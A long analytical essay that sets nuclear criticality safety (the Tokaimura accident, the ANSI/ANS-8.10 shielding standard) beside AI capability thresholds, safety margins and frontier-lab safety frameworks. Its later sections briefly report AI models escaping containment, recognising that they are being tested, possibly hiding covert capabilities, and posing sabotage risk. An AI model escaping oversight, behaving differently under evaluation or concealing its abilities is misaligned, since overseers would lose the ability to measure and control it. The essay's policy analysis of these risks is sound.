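At Novosibirsk, safe tanks slowly changed shape until they were no longer safe. Two years later, on 30 September 1999, workers at a fuel plant in the Japanese village of Tokaimura used a vessel without a safe shape instead of the safe ones. The resulting accident killed two workers. It is the latest of the 22 known process accidents and the first to give measurable doses of radiation to members of the public.

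The plant belonged to JCO, a subsidiary of Sumitomo Metal Mining. JCO mostly processed uranium enriched to 5% or less for ordinary power reactors, but it had a small building for special orders of uranium enriched up to 20%. In September 1999 three workers there were preparing uranium enriched to 18.8% for Joyo, an experimental reactor. They had to dissolve uranium powder in acid, mix the solution until it was uniform, and fill containers for shipping. The NRC (2000) reports that JCO had not made this product for about three years. Two of the three men had never run the process, and the third had only a few months' experience of it.

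### Seven permitted batches

The licence set a mass limit for each batch. In the licensed procedure, as McLaughlin and colleagues describe it, workers dissolved one batch at a time and sent the solution to narrow columns of favourable geometry. According to the IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission* (1999), the columns also controlled how much solution reached a wide precipitation tank used in a later step. The tank did not have a favourable geometry, and the cooling water around it reflected escaping neutrons back in, so the tank depended on the batch limit to stay subcritical.

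The company's own procedure already departed from the licence, and the workers then departed from both:

| Step | Licence | Company procedure from 1996 | September 1999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dissolving the powder | Dissolution tank | Steel buckets | Steel buckets |
| Mixing the solution | Narrow column | Narrow column | Wide precipitation tank |
| Amount in the mixing vessel | One batch | One batch | Nearly seven batches |

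The workers chose the tank for convenience. The columns drained only about 10 cm above the floor, so it was awkward to get a container underneath. The tank had a stirrer and made filling the containers much easier.

On 29 September they poured four batches into the tank and finished for the day. They added two more the next morning. At about 10.35 a.m. one man was standing on the stairs pouring in the seventh and last batch while another held the funnel. The alarms sounded when less than a tenth of that batch was left in the flask.

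Each batch was within its limit, but the total was almost seven times that limit. A limit on batch size protects a vessel only if something also stops people from combining batches in it. The columns would have kept all seven batches subcritical, but the tank had room for all of them and was too wide to prevent criticality.

The one-batch limit had a generous margin, because six batches were not enough to start the reaction. That margin would have covered an ordinary mistake, such as adding one batch too many. But unlike the operators at Seversk, these workers had not lost count. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999), from the main Japanese inquiry, shows that JCO was mixing the solution in uniform lots of about six batches each. Mixing a whole lot in one vessel therefore meant using about six times the limit.

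The workers' single decision to mix everything in the tank also defeated both controls, because the tank lacked the favourable geometry and the combined contents exceeded the mass limit. The NRC concluded that the plant had lost the protection of the double contingency principle. The Nuclear Safety Commission recommended limiting the volume of such equipment as well as the mass of its contents.

### How the procedure drifted

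JCO moved away from its licence over several years. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Judgement on JCO Criticality Accident*, an article from a group critical of the nuclear industry, traces the first step to the customer, a government corporation. After the 1984 safety review, the corporation asked for large uniform lots, so that each lot would need only one quality test instead of one per batch. JCO at first used "cross-blending", mixing the solution across many small cans. In the 1990s it switched to the columns.

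Accounts differ on whether the licence covered mixing in the columns. McLaughlin and colleagues and the IAEA treat it as the approved method, but Nuke Info Tokyo writes that the safety reviewers examined no mixing method. The Nuclear Safety Commission found that the reviewers had concentrated on the design of the equipment and that the documents did not adequately describe this part of the work, which may explain the disagreement.

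The buckets came into use around 1993, according to *An Analysis of Tokaimura Nuclear Criticality Accident* by Tsuchiya, Tanabe and colleagues. They saved about an hour of dissolving time. In 1996 the company wrote them into its own procedure. The manufacturing and quality assurance divisions approved the change, but the safety management division never reviewed it. Spokesmen later told reporters that the company had not submitted the procedure to the regulator because it knew the regulator would refuse it.

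In 1995 and 1996 workers mixed about as much uranium in a column as their colleagues later put in the tank, but the column's shape kept the solution subcritical. The 1999 crew told investigators they had thought the tank would be safe because of those earlier runs. The columns had protected people so well from the consequences of breaking the mass limit that the limit seemed unimportant.

Before they started, the crew asked one of the company's experts, who told them that mixing in the tank was safe. The expert apparently thought they meant low-enriched uranium. Kobayashi and Tamura write in *Accident caused due to a critical phenomenon of nuclear fission* that the company gave its permission orally the day before the accident. A written request might have forced someone to state the enrichment.

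The NRC puts much of the blame on training. It argues that the operators would probably not have taken the shortcut if they had understood how the safety limits changed with enrichment. That is plausible, but the expert presumably knew more than they did and still gave the wrong answer.

JCO was also short of money. Its sales had fallen by almost half between 1991 and 1998, and it had cut its technical staff from 34 to 20. Tsuchiya and colleagues blame senior managers' poor awareness of risk, combined with "kaizen", the Japanese practice of continuous improvement. At JCO, workers often changed the process and the company revised the manual afterwards. The safety control manager was also in charge of quality control, so the same person had to satisfy the customer and check that the shortcuts were safe.

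The crew's own reasons were more ordinary. They found the column inconvenient and the working conditions bad. New colleagues were due in October, and the crew wanted to finish this stage so that they could train them from the beginning of the process. Fujino (2002), in *もうひとつの連鎖反応* ("Another Chain Reaction"), quotes Kazuo Furuta's warning that blaming a wicked company and lazy workers misses the essential lesson. Furuta traces some of the causes to very minor events.

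The height of a drain is one such detail. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *緊急提言・中間報告のポイント*, a summary of the inquiry's interim report, lists the company's lack of effort to improve its equipment as a possible background cause. If JCO had raised the columns, the workers would have had much less reason to use the tank.

### Twenty hours

After the first burst, the reaction settled at a lower power, which fell by only about half over the next 17 hours. Hisashi Ouchi, who was holding the funnel, received a dose of 16 to 20 gray-equivalent, a unit that accounts for the greater harm neutrons do. He died on 21 December. Masato Shinohara, who was pouring, received 6 to 10 and died the following April. The third man, who was at a desk a few metres away, received 1 to 4.5 and left hospital after almost three months.

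Gamma radiation alarms sounded in three buildings, and everyone left. But radiation at the assembly point was far above normal, so people moved again. Near the site, the neutron dose was several times the gamma dose, and in places ten times, but JCO had no neutron monitors. Specialists from nearby nuclear sites had to bring detectors. After 5 p.m., more than six hours into the accident, neutron measurements at the boundary finally showed that the reaction was still going.

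JCO did not tell the fire service that this was a nuclear accident. The three firefighters who took the workers to hospital received between 6 and 13 millisieverts (a millisievert is a tenth of a rem). At 3 p.m. the mayor of Tokaimura, who had received no guidance from the national or regional government, recommended that everyone within 350 metres leave, and about 160 people did. At 10.30 p.m. the regional government advised some 310,000 people within 10 km to stay indoors.

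McLaughlin and colleagues report that about 90% of the evacuated residents received less than 5 millisieverts, and none received more than 25. The Japan Times' *Six JCO employees sentenced over fatal '99 nuclear accident* (2003) reports that 663 residents were irradiated, but World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999* lists 119 people, including workers, who received more than 1 millisievert.

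The evacuation probably significantly reduced the dose to those living closest. Investigators estimated from radioactivity in coins from houses near the boundary that anyone who stayed there throughout the accident would have received about 100 millisieverts from neutrons. Even an immediate evacuation would have prevented only part of that dose, because about half the fissions took place in the first few minutes.

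The reaction continued until the next morning. Specialists spent about an hour on computer modelling and concluded that draining the cooling water might make the tank subcritical. Small teams of JCO employees made ten trips to the pipes outside the building between 2.35 and 6.04 a.m. When they first opened the piping, only some of the water drained, and the power dropped to about a quarter and levelled off. They then forced out the rest of the water with argon gas, which ended the reaction at about 6.15.

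Afterwards a crew pumped in boric acid to keep the tank subcritical. JCO had none on site and had to get it from a laboratory 10 km away. The 24 employees who helped stop the reaction received up to about 48 millisieverts each by later estimates, although one early dosimeter reading was about 120.

### What the plant went without

JCO was unprepared because its licence was based on the judgement that a criticality accident was not credible. The NRC quotes the safety review as finding "no possibility of criticality accident occurrence due to malfunction and other failures". No equipment malfunctioned on 30 September, but the reviewers' conclusion had also relied heavily on people following the approved procedure.

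Once the reviewers had reached that conclusion, nobody required a criticality alarm. The national disaster plan did not cover the plant, and JCO had no specific requirements for training operators in criticality. During the accident, officials were slow to recognise what was happening and to plan how to stop it, partly because they had believed it could not happen. A single mistaken judgement had weakened prevention and removed most of the means of limiting the harm. AI testers would take the same risk if they judged that a model could not escape and therefore went without monitoring or a shutdown plan.

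Under the NRC's later guidance, a plant could not dismiss such a shortcut as not credible, because the workers had an obvious motive. A reviewer who had watched someone fill a container from the columns might have noticed that motive. JCO had a reason to keep the tank, which had a legitimate use in another process. But the columns could protect people only while the solution was in them, and a wide tank with a stirrer was within reach. The Nuclear Safety Commission wants future reviewers to ask how people might use equipment in unintended ways, and to require designs that guard against this.

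Inspectors might also have noticed the drift, but accounts of their visits conflict. The NRC writes that the regulator had not inspected the plant since 1992. The IAEA mentions a 1995 inspection of only a storage area, and the World Nuclear Association says officials visited twice a year but never while the plant was operating. None of these accounts describes an inspector watching the process while it was changing. In 1997, after a fire and explosion at another nuclear site nearby, the regulator considered inspecting JCO but decided against it because the company had reported no incidents.

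### Inquiry, new laws and a trial

The government's inquiry committee belonged to the Nuclear Safety Commission, which had been consulted on the 1984 licence. The committee still criticised the licensing review and the lack of effective inspections. It called for periodic and unannounced inspections, and for Japan to replace the idea of "absolute safety" with risk assessment. By the time the committee published its final report in December 1999, the government had revised the law on nuclear regulation and adopted a new one on nuclear emergencies. The regulator revoked JCO's licence early in 2000.

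The NRC decided that a similar accident was unlikely at American commercial plants and that its oversight needed no changes. It reasoned that its rules on procedures, training, alarms and inspections would have prevented the failures at JCO, and special inspections of plants with highly enriched uranium found no significant problems. But in its 2005 guidance, the NRC criticised weak administrative controls at American plants.

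In March 2003 the Mito District Court gave six JCO employees suspended sentences of two to three years for professional negligence and fined the company 1 million yen. It was Japan's first criminal case over a nuclear accident, and all six had pleaded guilty. The defence argued that the government shared the blame because its supervision had been poor. The presiding judge dismissed this as an attempt to shift responsibility, but considered heavy penalties unreasonable because other past and present executives were equally responsible for the inadequate safety procedures.

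Nuke Info Tokyo objects that the court never heard from the officials who had approved the safety review, or from the person at the customer who had asked for uniform lots. It also reports that the officer who reviewed the building's safety for the regulator was on loan from that customer.

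## ANSI/ANS-8.10: fewer safeguards when people are shielded

The chain reaction at Tokaimura produced about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ fissions and killed two workers. The one at Idaho in 1978 produced slightly more, about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ according to McLaughlin and colleagues, but it happened behind shielding and nobody received a significant dose. The standard ANSI/ANS-8.10 accounts for this difference by letting a plant use fewer safeguards against a criticality accident if shielding and confinement would protect people from the effects. Shielding stops direct radiation, and confinement keeps radioactive gas and dust from escaping.

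The foreword to the American Nuclear Society's *Criteria for Nuclear Criticality Safety Controls in Operations with Shielding and Confinement* (2015) traces the standard to a 1968 survey. The working group went through 13 drafts before a national committee adopted the first version in 1974. A 1983 revision added confinement to the title, which had mentioned only shielding, and set a limit on the dose to the public. The 2015 edition is still current, and the society's *NCSCC Org Chart* lists it as reaffirmed in February 2025.

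### One unlikely change instead of two

Under ANSI/ANS-8.10, the number of unlikely changes required by the double contingency principle "may be reduced to unity", so one unlikely change may be enough to cause an accident.

The formula for overlapping faults gives a rough estimate of how much protection a plant gives up by relying on one safeguard instead of two. Two independent faults that each start once in 50 years and last a day overlap about once in 460,000 years. If one such fault is enough to cause the accident, it happens about once in 50 years, or roughly 9,000 times as often. The second safeguard helps less if staff are slow to find faults. When each fault lasts a year, it makes the accident only about 25 times rarer.

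British inspectors call an event unlikely if it happens at most once in 50 years, and a good control should fail less often. But a plant with ten operations that each depended on a single control failing once in 50 years could expect an accident about every five years. The standard recommends keeping single-control operations to a minimum.

The standard also recommends that plants relying mainly on administrative controls write their procedures so that no "single, inadvertent departure" from them can cause an accident. An operator who forgets a neutron absorber or exceeds a mass limit once should therefore not be able to start a chain reaction, even behind a thick wall. The recommendation does not cover deliberate shortcuts like the one at Tokaimura.

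The standard relaxes safeguards largely for economic reasons. *ANSI/ANS-8.10-1983(R88)*, a 1996 conference summary, describes the relaxation as "reduced conservatism in equipment design and process operation" and cites the advice in ANSI/ANS-8.1 to recognise economic considerations. In the current edition of ANSI/ANS-8.1, the same sentence calls protecting workers and the public the dominant consideration. An appendix adds that companies should spend about as much on controlling criticality as on other hazards with similar consequences. By that reasoning, they should spend less on controlling criticality where shielding would keep an accident from hurting anyone.

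The American Nuclear Society's *Criteria for Nuclear Criticality Safety Controls in Operations with Shielding and Confinement* (1983) warned against reading the standard as discouraging extra safety features that a plant could conveniently add. The introduction to the 2015 edition omits that sentence.

### When a plant may use it

The main conditions limit the dose that people would receive during and after an accident. Nobody outside the shielded and confined area should receive more than 10 rem, and nobody outside the restricted area, where the company controls public access, should receive more than 0.5 rem. For comparison, the NRC's high-consequence category for workers starts at 100 rem. About a tenth of the residents evacuated at Tokaimura received more than 0.5 rem.

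The NRC's *Nuclear Criticality Safety Standards for Nuclear Materials Outside Reactor Cores* (2018) endorses the standard but lets companies use higher limits of 25 rem for workers and 5 rem for people outside the area the company controls. No evacuated resident at Tokaimura received more than 2.5 rem, so their doses would have been within the NRC's limit for the public.

Operators must run the process remotely from outside the shielded area. Distance may replace some or all of the shielding, as it did for the remote experiments at Los Alamos. The standard also lets plants count shielding they built for other reasons, such as the heavy shielding they need to handle highly radioactive used reactor fuel. The standard doesn't cover critical experiments or give engineering specifications for the shielding.

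ANSI/ANS-8.10's relaxed requirements stop applying when someone enters the shielded area. If a technician enters a normally unoccupied cell to repair a pump, for example, ANSI/ANS-8.1 applies until the technician leaves. A process that relied on a single safeguard might then need another, or staff might have to remove the fissile material before the technician enters. Managers decide which standard governs each operation, so they need to know who is inside and what the process is doing.

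### Does it contradict ANSI/ANS-8.1?

ANSI/ANS-8.1 requires a process to stay subcritical under all credible abnormal conditions. Someone asked the American Nuclear Society (ANS) how this could be consistent with ANSI/ANS-8.10, which allows processes in which one unlikely change could cause an accident. In a reply published in May 2026, ANS said the standards do not contradict each other. It said both exist to protect people, but ANSI/ANS-8.10 focuses more on protecting them from an accident than on preventing one.

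The reply depends on the word "credible", which ANSI/ANS-8.1 leaves to professional judgement. Managers may define it less strictly for a shielded process, so an event that staff must guard against in an open room may fall outside the rule in a shielded cell.

This makes the two standards formally consistent, but it stretches the meaning of "credible", because a wall changes what an accident would do to people without affecting whether a valve will leak. The reply also contains a "yes" to the question of whether a single credible abnormal condition may lead to an accident, which is hard to reconcile with treating the same condition as not credible. ANSI/ANS-8.10 is clearer, requiring that accidents not occur under such conditions "where personnel are at risk".

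American regulation leaves much less room for relaxing safeguards when people are shielded. As of July 2026, the *Performance requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations require prevention to be the primary protection, with no exception for shielded plants. In its 2005 guidance, the NRC quotes its own explanation of the rule, that "an inadvertent nuclear criticality should be avoided" whatever the dose. A company that plans only to limit the harm does not comply and must find more controls. The NRC accepts that prevention alone may not be enough on "extraordinarily rare occasions", but the company must then show convincingly that it has no practicable alternative.

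The same guidance counts any credible failure of a single safeguard as an abnormal condition, so a licensed plant that would become critical after such a failure would break the rule, however thick its walls were. The NRC's endorsement of ANSI/ANS-8.10 does not change this, because the agency's regulatory guides cannot replace regulations. The issue may come up more often. Power Magazine reports that the licensing changes the NRC proposed in June 2026 also cover the reprocessing of used fuel, which needs heavy shielding anyway.

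### What happened behind the walls

The evidence for allowing fewer safeguards when people are shielded comes from past accidents in shielded plants. ANSI/ANS-8.10 describes their consequences as mainly disruption and its costs. McLaughlin and colleagues likewise report that accidents in shielded facilities caused no doses above current occupational limits.

Idaho had two such accidents before the one in 1978. On 25 January 1961, on the fifth day of operation after a shutdown of nearly a year, a bubble of compressed air probably pushed uranium solution from a narrow section of an evaporator into a wide one above it. The solution briefly became critical. Everyone left promptly, and nobody received more than 0.06 rem. The accident happened at 9.50 a.m., and managers let people back into the building at 2.45 p.m. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* credits the concrete walls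 and a ventilation system that kept radioactive gas out of the work areas.

The accident on 16 October 1959 fits the claim less well. Operators were blowing air through narrow storage tanks to mix the uranium solution inside. The pressure gauge for one bank of tanks wasn't working, and an operator opened the air valve too far. The air pushed solution over a high loop in a pipe, which started a siphon, and about 200 litres drained into a large waste tank in an underground cell. The chain reaction lasted about 20 minutes and produced about 4 × 10¹⁹ fissions, roughly 15 times as many as in any other known process accident.

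The shielding stopped the direct radiation even from this accident. But radioactive gas got into the building, and two people received 50 and 32 rem from it. Another 17 received smaller doses.

These figures exceed the American whole-body limit of 5 rem a year, but they may still be consistent with the statement about occupational limits. Most of the dose probably came from beta radiation, which mainly affects the skin, where the limit is 50 rem. Idaho National Laboratory describes the two people's exposure as beta doses and says it had no detectable medical consequences. The record therefore supports the standard's claim about serious harm to people, but it includes few accidents, and the confinement failed in the largest one.

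### How large an accident could be

A company can rely on a barrier only if it knows roughly what the barrier has to withstand. Criticality specialists can estimate this because heat and gas bubbles limit each burst. In experiments with solutions, the first burst usually produced about 10¹⁵ fissions per litre, and several times that when the reaction grew very quickly. None of the process accidents with solutions exceeded this range. An engineer can therefore estimate the first burst from how much liquid a vessel can hold.

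The total is harder to estimate because the reaction may continue after the first burst. In the 1959 accident, that burst probably accounted for less than 1% of the fissions. The total was so high because the tank held a lot of liquid, and the reaction went on until nearly half of it had boiled away.

Designers can allow for some error by making the wall thicker. Suppose that an accident would give someone a dose D₀ without any shielding, and that each layer of concrete cuts the dose to a tenth. Behind n layers, the dose is

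D = D₀/10ⁿ.

If D₀ is 10,000 rem, three layers reduce it to 10 rem, the limit in the standard. If the accident is ten times as large, the dose behind the same three layers is 100 rem, and a fourth layer would reduce it to 10. These numbers are invented, and real shielding does not follow the formula exactly, but they show why a rough estimate of the accident's size can be good enough. The estimate does need an upper limit, because without one no number of layers would be certain to suffice. AI testers who relied on containment in the same way would need a comparable upper limit on the harm a model could do.

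McLaughlin and colleagues compare the effects of criticality accidents on people and the environment to those of small chemical explosions on a laboratory bench. They found no significant radiation consequences beyond the site in any of the 22 process accidents. Because the effects are so local, a wall around one cell can be enough to protect people.

### Ways around the barrier

A thicker concrete wall would not have helped in 1959, because the gas bypassed it through vent lines and drain connections that the plant needed to operate. The formula above applies only to radiation that goes through the wall. The two people with the highest doses passed floor drains where the gas was coming out. Before restarting, the plant fitted new valves and water traps and restricted the use of air for mixing.

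Those two people were evacuating when they passed the drains. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest reconsidering whether evacuation procedures are appropriate in shielded plants, where people may be safer staying put, but they think leaving at once by the marked route would probably have reduced the doses in 1959.

A single event could also both cause an accident and damage the barrier. An earthquake, for example, might spill solution into an unsafe shape and crack the cell wall. A plant that had given up its second safeguard could then neither prevent the accident nor protect people from it. The standard has a separate provision on the structural integrity of the shielding and confinement. The problem is harder for AI tests because the system inside may find its own way out, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

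### Who accepts the losses

ANSI/ANS-8.10 permits a higher likelihood of an accident only "if these consequences are acceptable", meaning the disruption and costs that remain once people are safe. It does not specify who should decide whether they are acceptable. If the only loss is a shutdown, the company can reasonably decide for itself, since it will pay most of the cost.

Even then, it is hard to predict how long an accident will close a plant. McLaughlin and colleagues found that the length of a closure seemed to depend on administrative considerations rather than the severity of the accident. Y-12 was running again within three days of an accident that gave eight people significant doses, while Novosibirsk stayed closed for about three months after one that gave nobody a significant dose.

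Other people may also bear losses that a dose limit does not measure. Most of the residents who had to leave their homes at Tokaimura received less than 0.5 rem, so a company that considered only the standard's limit for the public would have counted their losses as zero.

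## Capability thresholds and safety margins in AI rules and company policies

The limits in a nuclear plant are figures such as a mass in kilograms or a width in centimetres, and designers can calculate roughly how far each one is from criticality. Regulators and AI companies have begun to set capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The European Union has come closest to a nuclear-style safety margin by asking companies, in its code of practice, to leave one. But neither the code nor the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind give a figure for the margin.

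### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models. These are currently models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, 2025). The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code describing how companies can meet these duties, and released it on 10 July 2025. The code's rules on severe risks are in its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025).

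The chairs' statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* calls the Code a voluntary tool. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. The duties it helps companies meet are compulsory. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to a model or recalling it. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Ignoring the Code's safety margin is therefore not illegal in itself, but a company that does so must show the Commission that it has met its duties in some other way.

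The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines a series of tiers. The tiers must be measurable and must describe what a model can do, though they may also account for how it tends to behave. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached, so a company whose model reaches its highest tier has to define another.

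A full risk assessment takes a lot of work, and a model can change considerably during training. Under the Code, companies should therefore run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points during the model's life. The company chooses the trigger points and has to justify them. It may base them on time, training computation, stage of development, or changes in who can use the model and which tools it has. A worrying result should lead to a broader or deeper assessment. The lighter tests serve some of the same purpose as the counters in a critical experiment.

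Measure 4.1 contains the safety margin. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a margin that is "appropriate" for that risk and allows for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance because someone gives it better tools.
- The tests may have failed to draw out everything the model can do, which evaluators call under-elicitation. The company should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
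- The safeguards may fail, because people get round them, switch them off or subvert them.

The third allowance matters in practice. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the gap had lasted eleven months without the company noticing, and Anthropic revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

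If a company finds the risk unacceptable even after adding safeguards, the Code requires it to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, or to improve the safeguards and assess the risk again.

The weak point is that each company writes its own tiers and decides how large a margin is appropriate. ANSI/ANS-8.1 also leaves much to professional judgement, but the engineers who use it can at least calculate k. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has published a template for companies that want to write a framework based largely on the Code, but does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels (METR, 2025).

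### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

One company, Anthropic, once gave its safety margin as a number. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, it promised to test for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The tests were meant to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the danger level.

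The two numbers fit together. Suppose that a model narrowly passes a test, so it is just over six times short of the danger level. It can then grow fourfold before the next test, which leaves a factor of

6/4 = 1.5.

Anthropic would therefore have had a second chance to notice the danger before the model reached it. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase, so the companies did not agree on how large an increase was safe.

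The scheme depended on predicting what a model with six times the effective compute could do. In an October 2024 entry in its policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its techniques could not make such predictions with confidence. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the buffer and had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought this posed little risk while capabilities were improving smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

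Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used a vaguer test, which let the company deploy a model without stronger safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic also extended the interval between evaluations to six months, because it had found that testers elicited less of the models' capabilities when they were rushed.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, replacing the fixed schedule of tests with Risk Reports, which set out the evidence on all its public models and some internal ones and estimate the overall risk. The first version had committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for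 the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow on its own. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace.

Critics saw this as a retreat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy campaigner, accused the company of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. His defense is reasonable for the old buffer, since a promise to keep a sixfold distance is of little use if nobody can measure it, but it does not explain why the company also weakened its commitment to pause.

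### The thresholds in use

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest, took effect on 8 July 2026 and has four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new kinds. The third concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely through sabotage.

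The fourth threshold covers models that automate research, and for now Anthropic applies it only to AI research. The threshold is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example of doubling, training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two years' progress in one year would be a gain of 9² = 81. Doubling the researchers' productivity might achieve much less.

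These thresholds include some numbers, but none is a safety margin. The policy does suggest that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure, which would work like a plant's everyday operating limits.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, uses two capability levels. In a post on that version, OpenAI describes High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to open entirely new ones. Models with High capability need adequate safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability also need them during development.

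The levels are hard to measure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, argues that the High level for biology and chemistry could mean helping 0.01% of novices to create a threat or helping all of them. A tester cannot say how far a model is from the High level when its definition allows both readings.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to having a built-in safety margin. It defines "critical capability levels" and plans early warning tests with an alert threshold, meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold.

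| Framework | When the company tests or reports | What happens near a threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models | The company explains whether it thinks a model has crossed the threshold and whether the benefits justify the risk. |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Before release, and during development for Critical capability | A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical one needs them during development too. |
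| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Early warning tests at intervals that depend on the rate of progress | An alert leads to a closer assessment and a plan for safeguards. |

### When a company cannot rule a threshold out

Test results often leave it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. Soviet nuclear experimenters handled similar uncertainty with a rule to assume that every unmeasured system was critical. AI companies have sometimes taken a similar approach. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for its stricter safeguards, but it applied them because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

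By February 2026 Anthropic was having the same difficulty with automated research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required one only for models that had crossed the threshold.

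OpenAI faced a more urgent case. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

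Before it had a firmer result, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company attributed these steps partly to Astra and partly to the escape of its models in July.

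OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff could not show within another 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the work. It also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release.

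A company that adds safeguards as soon as it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold will sometimes pay for safeguards it did not need. Waiting for proof saves that money, but the model may already be dangerous by the time the proof arrives. Anthropic's policy takes the second approach in one important place, requiring an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the company concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research. A strong suspicion does not trigger this requirement, although the trust that elects most of the company's board can ask for a review at any time.

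### Why the distance is hard to measure

Nuclear engineers can express all their allowances as changes in k and add them up. If a calculation might be wrong by 0.02 and they want a further 0.05 for unknown problems, they can require a calculated k of no more than 0.93 (these figures are invented). Nobody can add the three allowances in Measure 4.1 this way, because they have no common unit. A gain in capability might appear as a higher test score, under-elicitation as a success rate that is too low, and the failure of a safeguard as a probability.

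Lawmakers and companies have used training compute to set thresholds because it has a unit. But it measures what went into a model, and two models trained with the same compute can differ in ability. A model can also improve after training with better tools or more time to work on a problem.

AI testers also have no validated way to calculate how close a model is to being dangerous. Criticality specialists check their calculations against experiments in which a real assembly became critical, so they know roughly how large the errors are. An equivalent check for AI would need cases in which models of known ability did or did not cause a catastrophe. Researchers can study parts of the problem, such as whether a model helps people with laboratory work, but they cannot run the whole experiment to see which test score corresponds to catastrophe.

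Moreover, a test gives only a lower bound on ability. If a model solves a problem, it can solve that problem, but if it fails, the tester may have used the wrong prompt or given it too few attempts. Suppose that a model succeeds at a dangerous task 5% of the time. A tester who tries once will probably see a failure. If the tester allows 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

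1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Anthropic made a mistake of this kind in its early evaluations. In October 2024, it acknowledged that some of them had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. The company thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low, and it began tracking such gaps.

Even a long series of failures is less reassuring than it looks. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about

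3/n

at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 failures that is 3%, and at this rate someone who made another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also assumes that this person does no better than the tester at prompting the model. A determined attacker might do much better.

Unlike uranium, a model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's August report lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

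Tests can also overstate the danger. A model that does well in a written test may be of little use in a real laboratory, as the trial with 153 participants suggested. The lower bound applies only to the ability that the test measures, and causing harm may require more than that ability.

Tests can also become too easy. Once a model solves nearly every problem in a set, its score sets only a lower bound on its ability. According to the same security blogger, this had happened to Anthropic's best tests of AI research by August 2026. The company then had to rely more on other evidence, such as the speed of its own progress.

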